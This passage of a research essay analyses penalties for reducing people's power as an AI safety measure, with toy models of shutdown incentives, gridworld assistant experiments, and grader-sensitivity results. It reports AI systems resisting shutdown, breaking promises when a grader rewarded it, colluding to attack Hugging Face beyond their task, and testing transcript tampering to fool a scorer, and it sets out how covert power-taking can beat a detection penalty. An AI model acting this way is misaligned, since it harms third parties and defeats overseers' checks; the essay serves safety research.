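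If the designers add the button after fixing the baseline at 100 goals, disabling it incurs no penalty, so the robot disables it at any p above zero. Unlike a penalty that covers only losses, Heitzig and Potham's objective at least gives the robot a reason to offer people a new way to stop it.

### A charge on shutdown in the fork

In the fork example, suppose that shutdown carries a charge of d per step, the k other end states carry none, and the robot maximizes its average reward. If the task reward for shutdown is x, the robot shuts down only if all k other rewards are below x − d. For x above d, this has probability (x − d)^k, and for lower x it cannot happen. Averaging over x gives:

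probability that staying on is optimal = 1 − (1 − d)^(k+1)/(k + 1)

| Charge d on shutdown | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 3, a penalty of 0.25 on every way of staying on lowered the probability of staying on from 0.75 to 0.50. Applying the same penalty only to shutdown raises it from 0.75 to about 0.92. If both penalties apply, they cancel out and the probability is 0.75 again.

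The penalty for shutdown grows with the number of people the AI helps. If a robot serves 100 tenants and each would lose 0.05 of measured power without it, the total loss is 5. At λ = 2, the penalty is 10 per step, ten times the range of task rewards, so the robot never accepts shutdown.

Raising λ to deter harm also raises the penalty for shutdown. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during operation to limit the rate of violations. If a similar method treated shutdown as a violation, each increase in λ would make the AI more reluctant to stop. Designers could reduce the penalty by first installing a replacement that gives people the same help, since people would then lose nothing by switching off the old robot.

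### Exempting shutdown

Designers could also exempt shutdown from the penalty. *The Off-Switch Game* describes earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who found a general way to modify an agent's utility function so that the agent is indifferent to being switched off. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set the more precise aim of giving the agent an incentive to accept shutdown but none to shut itself down.

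An exemption that is too broad fails the second half of this aim. Suppose the robot can earn a one-time reward of 3 for a repair that permanently blocks the kitchen and cuts the resident's power from 0.6 to 0.3. At λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.6 per step, or a discounted total of 6, so the repair isn't worthwhile. But if all penalties stop at shutdown, the robot can make the repair, incur the 0.6 penalty for one step and switch itself off, for a net gain of 2.4.

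To prevent this, designers can exempt only the loss of the AI's help from the penalty. After shutdown, the penalty would still apply if people had less power than they would have had without the AI. The robot would then receive a penalty of 0.6 per step for the resident's blocked kitchen, whether it was on or off.

Even a careful exemption gives the AI no reason to leave its off switch alone unless the measure of people's power includes their ability to switch the AI off.

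An AI may also accept shutdown but not changes to its goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a particular kind of agent in simulations of a few toy universes, then proves that, in a broad range of universes, such an agent is corrigible, meaning it lets people stop it. The agent still has an incentive to preserve its reward function. Similarly, a robot with a power-loss penalty might accept being switched off but oppose a reduction in λ if it expected that it would then take more power from people.

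### Policing other people

If the penalty covers losses from every cause, the AI also has a reason to control people who might reduce each other's power. In the sushi experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty created this incentive, since an agent with no penalty usually left the customer's dish alone. Turner and colleagues ran a similar test in *Conservative Agency*, where an agent could block a pallet moving towards a person. Of the seven agents compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline interfered.

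The result could be much worse with people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a tenant will do something that reduces the measured power of each of 100 neighbours by 0.5. The expected total loss is 0.5. If locking up the tenant would reduce the tenant's power by 0.4, the AI faces a smaller penalty for locking them up than for leaving them free, whatever the value of λ.

The AI may protect people from their own choices. One example in the 2025 paper is a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power because it gives them another option. But with γ = 0.99 and 100 other options, the robot lets them have it only if their chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. Otherwise, it withholds the pill or takes it away.

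An AI can prevent losses like these more easily if it has cameras, locks and the strength to overrule people, so the penalty can make power useful to an AI whose task doesn't require any. The penalty also gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody has relied on it, because it can't prevent losses while it is off.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the AI only for losses it causes, by comparing people's power with what they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Agents with such baselines left the pallet alone. The AI then has no reason to stop people from harming each other, but designers may accept this to avoid having the AI police people.

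With a baseline of continued inaction, the AI still has a reason to control people it has influenced. If the robot teaches a tenant to pick locks, it is penalized for every burglary that would not have happened otherwise, so it has a reason to keep watch on that tenant. A baseline of one step of inaction avoids this if the measure covers a long enough period. The robot is then penalized for the expected burglaries when it gives the lesson, and it gains nothing by preventing them later.

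### Harm followed by compensation

Some penalties end once the AI has repaired the damage, so it can do harm first and repair it later. An AI that plans to do this needs to stay on until the repair is finished. Suppose the robot borrows a tenant's only key to speed up its work, which reduces the tenant's measured power by 0.3, and plans to return it after five steps. At λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the penalty for five steps is about 2.5. If somebody switches the robot off right after it borrows the key and the key is lost, the penalty continues forever and totals 6. The robot would therefore give up as much as 3.5 in task reward to delay shutdown until it has returned the key. Ending all penalties at shutdown would remove this incentive, but it would also let the robot escape the penalty for harm by switching itself off.

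Compensation is a greater problem if the AI gets credit for increasing people's power, because one person's gain can then offset another's loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested an assistant that maximizes the sum of its user's and a bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, this objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all the layouts, it also reduced the user's reward.

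The cap on credit that Alamdari and colleagues use removes the AI's incentive to offset one person's losses by accumulating gains for another. It also stops the AI from valuing its own help above the baseline, so the AI loses nothing by being shut down if the baseline excludes that help.

But with a fixed baseline, the AI can still do harm after raising someone's power above it. If the robot raises the resident's power from 0.6 to 0.9, it can later take away 0.3 without penalty. It can also threaten to do so, which gives it leverage over a resident who has come to rely on its help. Raising the baseline to 0.9 would protect the resident from the threat but make shutdown count as a loss of 0.3.

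Using one step of inaction as the baseline for the penalty partly avoids this choice. If the robot takes back a key it gave the resident, it is penalized, because the resident would still have the key if the robot had done nothing. If somebody switches the robot off and it does nothing to stop them, it receives no penalty, because its conduct matches the baseline. However, this protects only help that lasts without further effort from the robot. If the resident relies on the robot to unlock the study every morning, the robot can refuse without penalty, because refusing is the same as doing nothing.

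## Whether trained systems respond to the penalty as optimal ones would

The sixth premise of the argument for the penalty is that trained systems respond to it as optimal ones would. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems only for optimal policies and left extending them to learned policies for future work.

### Decision-makers that can change course

Turner and Tadepalli did part of that work in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Every decision-maker in their theory has a parameter, such as the reward function that designers use in training. The decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can switch its choice from the first set to the second. In the simplest version, the same rearrangement has to do this for every parameter value that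 leads to the first set.

This condition does not require the decision-maker to maximize anything. In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so most of the numbers lead to B.

A stronger version requires n rearrangements. Each must switch the choice from the first set to the second and produce a parameter setting that is still allowed, and no two may produce the same setting. In every orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour the second set as favour the first. If every allowed reward includes the penalty, a rearrangement may produce a setting that is not allowed, as happened for optimal agents in the fork example.

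It also matters whether a learner chooses actions by their immediate reward or by their long-term outcome. Suppose a game offers five first moves, four of them fatal. A simple learner tries each move a few times and then repeats whichever gave the highest immediate reward. Rearranging the rewards can make it choose any of the five, so under most settings it picks a fatal one. The tendency to stay alive appears only if changing the rewards changes which long-term outcome the learner brings about. The simple learner in this example wouldn't respond to a penalty that arrived several steps after the action that caused it.

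### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game's own rewards are rare, which makes it hard for learning algorithms. In the example, designers reward the player at the end of each episode with a set amount for each item it holds, and they can change these amounts.

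DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train a policy that leaves the first room, whatever the items are worth. It is therefore not retargetable, and the theorem does not apply to it. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms. The first room has only a key, while the others also give access to a sword. If this algorithm trains a policy that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make the policy leave. Go-Explore, which can explore the whole level, is more retargetable still. These claims come from reasoning about the game, not from training runs.

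Suppose the learner can finish with only one item, and the key is worth 5 and the sword 2. The better algorithm trains a policy that takes the key. If the two values are swapped, it trains a policy that leaves the room to get the sword. Now suppose another player needs the sword, and the designers subtract 4 whenever the learner takes it. With the values swapped, taking the sword is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and taking the key is worth 2, so the policy stays in the first room.

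This works only if the learner has taken the sword often enough to learn the penalty for doing so. If the other player is present in one training game out of a hundred, the average penalty is 0.04, and the sword still seems worth 4.96. A learner that hasn't learned to distinguish the games where somebody else needs the sword would take it every time, whereas an optimal policy would leave it alone in exactly those games.

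DQN would stay in the first room with or without the penalty. Designers who tested a penalty on such a weak learner would see no power-seeking and might conclude that the penalty had prevented it. With more training, the system could later become able to leave the room before it had ever experienced the penalty.

The paper conjectures that a procedure which approaches a retargetable one as it runs longer will show the same tendency after some finite time. A similar result might hold for the penalty, since a learner that tries everything often enough should come close to the best policy for the penalized reward. In a large environment, though, a learner that tries everything would also cause every kind of loss the penalty is supposed to prevent.

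### Goals that fit the training

According to the theorem by Krakovna and Kramar discussed earlier, when an agent faces a sufficiently new situation with n states to which it can keep returning, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with its training favour avoiding shutdown. A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1. For a room k steps away in which a robot can settle, that number is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so only rooms one step away count at γ = 0.5, but rooms up to 22 steps away count at γ = 0.9.

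The penalty narrows the set of goals compatible with training only where the system was penalized during training for reducing someone's power. Suppose that designers train the household robot in the flat with the penalty switched on, and that it learns to leave the kitchen door open. This training rules out a goal that favours locking the kitchen, but it is still compatible with goals such as keeping people's options open, keeping kitchen doors open, and avoiding whatever the designers' software penalizes. These three goals lead to the same behaviour in the flat, as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun, but they would lead to different behaviour in an office with a server room and no kitchen. If the flat's doors had no locks and the resident never lost any power, the penalty was always zero and did not rule out any goals.

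Suppose the robot could stay on in nine ways in the new situation, and its training covered six of them with penalties so heavy that no compatible goal prefers those six to shutdown. The theorem assumes no overlap with training, but the swap still works for the other three if the robot can reach them without passing through penalized states. In that case, partial coverage lowers the guaranteed share of goals that favour staying on from 9/10 to 3/4.

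Penalties can also violate the theorem's assumption that all rewards are zero or higher. Suppose the learned goal gives −3 for shutdown, which counts once, and −1 for each visit to a room, with an expected discounted number of visits of 5. Shutting down then totals −3 and staying on totals −5, so the robot shuts down. Swapping the two rewards changes the totals to −1 and −15, so it still shuts down. A robot that had learned to expect a penalty at every step would therefore accept shutdown, although it might also switch itself off before doing any work.

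The fraction n/(n + 1) treats all compatible goals as equally likely. If training favours simple goals, it might be more likely to produce a general reluctance to reduce people's options than a long list of forbidden doors, and the penalty would then work better than the fraction suggests. But avoiding whatever the software penalizes is also a simple goal, so training might favour that instead.

### Assistants in shared gridworlds

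*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports how trained assistants affected a bystander when their objective ignored the bystander's power. The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls, a simulated user, a simulated bystander, and movable boxes that blocked their way. The user and the bystander each planned a path to a goal cell and earned 1 point for reaching it, after which the goal reappeared elsewhere.

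Over 250 rounds of training, the assistant learned by trial and error to pursue one of two objectives. One was to maximize the user's empowerment, which doesn't require knowing the user's goal. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The reference policy for judging whether the bystander was disempowered was an assistant that acted at random.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of them.

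| Assistant's abilities | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any loss counts here, however small. Even so, where the figure is lowest, the bystander did at least as well as with a random assistant in 73% of layouts, although nothing in the assistant's objective protected them. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows.

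The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had opposite effects under the two objectives. According to the paper, an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less to gain from freezing. The choice of how to estimate the user's power therefore seems to have had a large effect on whether the assistant froze the bystander.

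The bystander lost empowerment in different ways. Some assistants that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Some that could also pull built a narrow gap and stood in it, but results varied widely between training runs on the same layout. An argument about the optimal policy wouldn't predict which runs would do this.

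In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it in place, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Whether a power-loss penalty would apply depends on the baseline. This experiment compares the assistant with one acting at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost no power and the penalty would not apply.

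The measure also doesn't account for what the trained assistant is about to do. To estimate empowerment, the published algorithm looks three steps ahead and assumes that everyone moves at random after the first action. It can detect a box in the way, but a bystander who is free for the moment would get much the same score whether or not the assistant was going to freeze them on the next step.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

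The closest direct test of the penalty is the same paper's experiment, described earlier, in which the objective was the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had fallen and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward and significantly raised the bystander's.

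The 106 layouts came from a new set of 110, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user therefore disempowered the bystander in 96% of the new set, compared with 27% to 56% for the same objective in the first experiment, so the new layouts were unusually prone to the problem.

The lack of effect in nearly half of the layouts has two possible explanations. The user's gain may have been larger than the bystander's loss, in which case even an optimal assistant would have accepted the loss, and weighting the bystander more heavily would have helped. Alternatively, training may have failed to find a better policy that existed, in which case the sixth premise was false in those layouts. The experiment weighted both people equally throughout, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

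A power-loss penalty does not reward raising anyone's power above the baseline, so it might hurt the user less than this objective did. In one layout the paper details, both people had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. A penalty with that baseline would have been zero, so the assistant could have kept helping the user until the bystander's empowerment fell back to the baseline.

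The researchers measured the user's and the bystander's empowerment but not the assistant's, so the experiment doesn't show that power-seeking fell. An assistant that stopped standing on the bystander's goal may have kept the same control over the boxes, or gained more. Researchers could check this by measuring how many arrangements of boxes each assistant could produce.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

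Large language models learn first from text and then, often, from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their output. Designers who wanted to penalize such a model for reducing others' power would have to build the penalty into the score. The model's response would then depend partly on whether it had learned to avoid reducing others' power or to satisfy the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their test sets the two apart:

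1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe a world where the grader rewards one thing and the developers want the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe them.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same task. If the behaviour switches with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

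The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The versions broke the promise at the following rates.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
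|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Part of this result supports the sixth premise. The late version responded far more strongly to what it thought the grader would reward, which makes it more like the reward-maximizing agents in the theorems. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of broken promises fell to 9%. If it had believed that the grader penalized taking power from people, it might well have stopped taking it.

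But the late version also broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the company's leadership demanded honesty. A model like this has a reason to protect people's power only where it expects the grader to check. Højmark and colleagues add that training against a misbehaviour may change the model's beliefs about what graders reward in that setting without changing its preferences.

The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report and, averaged over 14 evaluations, in harmless choices of coding style. Sensitivity to the grader grew during the run, with little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear in some evaluations and doubtful in others. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before. Safety training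 might also change these results.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Rewarding a model for exploiting gaps in how it is scored seems to make it attend to the grader more generally. Penalizing lost power might have the same effect if the model can exploit gaps in the formula used to measure it.

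These findings bear on Turner's warning that reward is not the target of the system it trains. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn a high reward without having any concept of reward. But in this run, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader wanted.

### Agents that expected a check

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

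The test told each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also obtained other people's credentials, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and got administrator access to a software repository inside OpenAI.

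None of this was part of their task. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so the attack is a case of instrumental power-seeking by trained systems. In 2022, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* stated that training an agent was not dangerous, because the agents of the time couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions, but this is no longer true.

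The agents were not optimal either. Within hours, they worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. According to METR, OpenAI had no check on how an agent got its flag, so submitting it would have earned a perfect score. The agents held back because they had read a paper about the test and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. An optimal agent that knew the real scoring rule would have had no need to attack anyone. These agents responded to a penalty they expected but nobody was applying.

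The agents expected a check and looked for ways around it. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. They developed a technique for making it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of it. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, never about deceiving people.

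Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group, although this was a smaller risk for agents that expected to fail anyway.

The incident is limited as evidence. It doesn't show that a power-loss penalty would have failed, because none was in place. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, and it relied heavily on AI tools to read the very long transcripts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research model.

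### Losses that users approve of

Another difficulty is that people in ordinary conversations may welcome the behaviour that a penalty is meant to discourage. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values.

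Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Developers who trained a system with the penalty mostly on coding tasks would therefore seldom penalize such losses, and the training would do little to rule out goals that cause them.

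Many power measures would miss these losses anyway, because the study defines the losses by what happens to people rather than by what people are able to do. If a user sends an ex-partner a message that the AI wrote and then regrets it, POWER, reachability and empowerment don't fall, because the user had the same options as before, including writing a different message. Heitzig and Potham's measure, which allows for human error, might register a loss.

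Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Positive ratings were less common than average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but more common than average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, perhaps because those users hadn't noticed. The ratings cover whole conversations, and people who leave them may not be typical users.

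If developers reward a model for approval, approval is part of the gain that a penalty has to outweigh. The study measured this pressure using a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and whose scores developers use as a reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. On these prompts, a penalty would have had little pressure to overcome, but the existing reward did little to reduce disempowering answers by itself. The researchers selected among finished answers, so the result doesn't show what long training on the same scores would produce.

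### Whether a penalty teaches concealment

A penalty might also suppress only the power-seeking that supervisors can see. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a general argument of this kind about advanced systems with misaligned goals:

1. Such a system behaves as people want for as long as it predicts that supervisors would penalize anything else.
2. This behaviour earns a high reward, so training reinforces the misaligned goals behind it.
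3. After training, the system notices that its circumstances have changed and seeks power more directly.

On this account, a power-loss penalty would change how the system behaves in training and leave its reason for wanting power intact.

Training can even reward concealment. Suppose an AI gains 5 by openly taking a resource from someone, or 4 by taking it covertly, which the measure detects one time in five. The penalty for a detected loss is 10. Taking the resource openly yields 5 − 10 = −5, taking it covertly yields 4 − 2 = 2 on average, and leaving it alone yields 0, so training would favour the covert method. Either raising the penalty to 25 or detecting half of the covert losses would reduce the average covert gain to 4 − 5 = −1. If the measure never detects the covert method, no penalty is large enough to discourage it.

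A power-loss penalty has one advantage over punishing suspicious-looking actions because it depends on what other people can do, and a locked door lowers their power whether or not the AI admits to locking it. In a simulation, the designers' software can read the state of every door. For a language model working on real computers, designers may have to measure power from logs and people's reports, and the agents in METR's investigation were already learning to falsify logs.

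The recent evidence fits parts of this argument. The late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader favored honesty, and the Hugging Face agents prepared to hide what they had done. But neither study examined training with a penalty for reducing others' power, so the claim that such a penalty would teach concealment is still a prediction.

### Dispositions beyond the formula

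*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the more hopeful possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways, across a wide enough range of situations, is not very hard if developers actively try. Evolution produced power-seeking humans, but nothing in that process was aimed at preventing power-seeking. The paper still leans towards expecting power-seeking by default from systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives.

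If the hopeful view is right, the penalty matters mostly for what a system learns from it. Each time the robot locks someone out and receives less reward, training changes it a little, and it might become generally reluctant to get in people's way. This is close to Turner's view that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. The reluctance could extend to losses that no formula expresses, including people's dependence on the robot when it keeps their keys and lends them back.

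Trained systems might then do better than optimal ones. At λ = 2, the optimal robot took control of the kitchen key to gain an extra 0.25 per step. A robot that had learned to leave people's keys alone would give up this gain, and the resident would be better off. The sixth premise would be false of this robot.

But this reluctance may not last if training continues on the same reward. Once the robot happens to take the key, it earns more, and each further training step makes taking it more likely. The o3 results give some reason for concern, since the model's behaviour came to depend more on the grader as the run went on. Developers could stop training early, or add the key to the formula once they notice the problem.

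The Hugging Face incident suggests that training can instil general dispositions that the score at hand doesn't reward, such as the agents' inclination to help one another. One researcher told METR that some training had taught agents to collaborate, which may explain this inclination. Here it led agents to join an attack, so developers can't assume that the dispositions that generalize from training will be the ones they hoped for.

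Højmark and colleagues' method could help show what a model has learned from a penalty. Researchers could train one copy of the model to believe that its grader penalizes taking power from people while its developers don't mind, and another copy to believe the reverse. The two copies would behave much the same if the model had learned to avoid reducing people's power as an end in itself, but the second would take power if the model had learned only to avoid the penalty.
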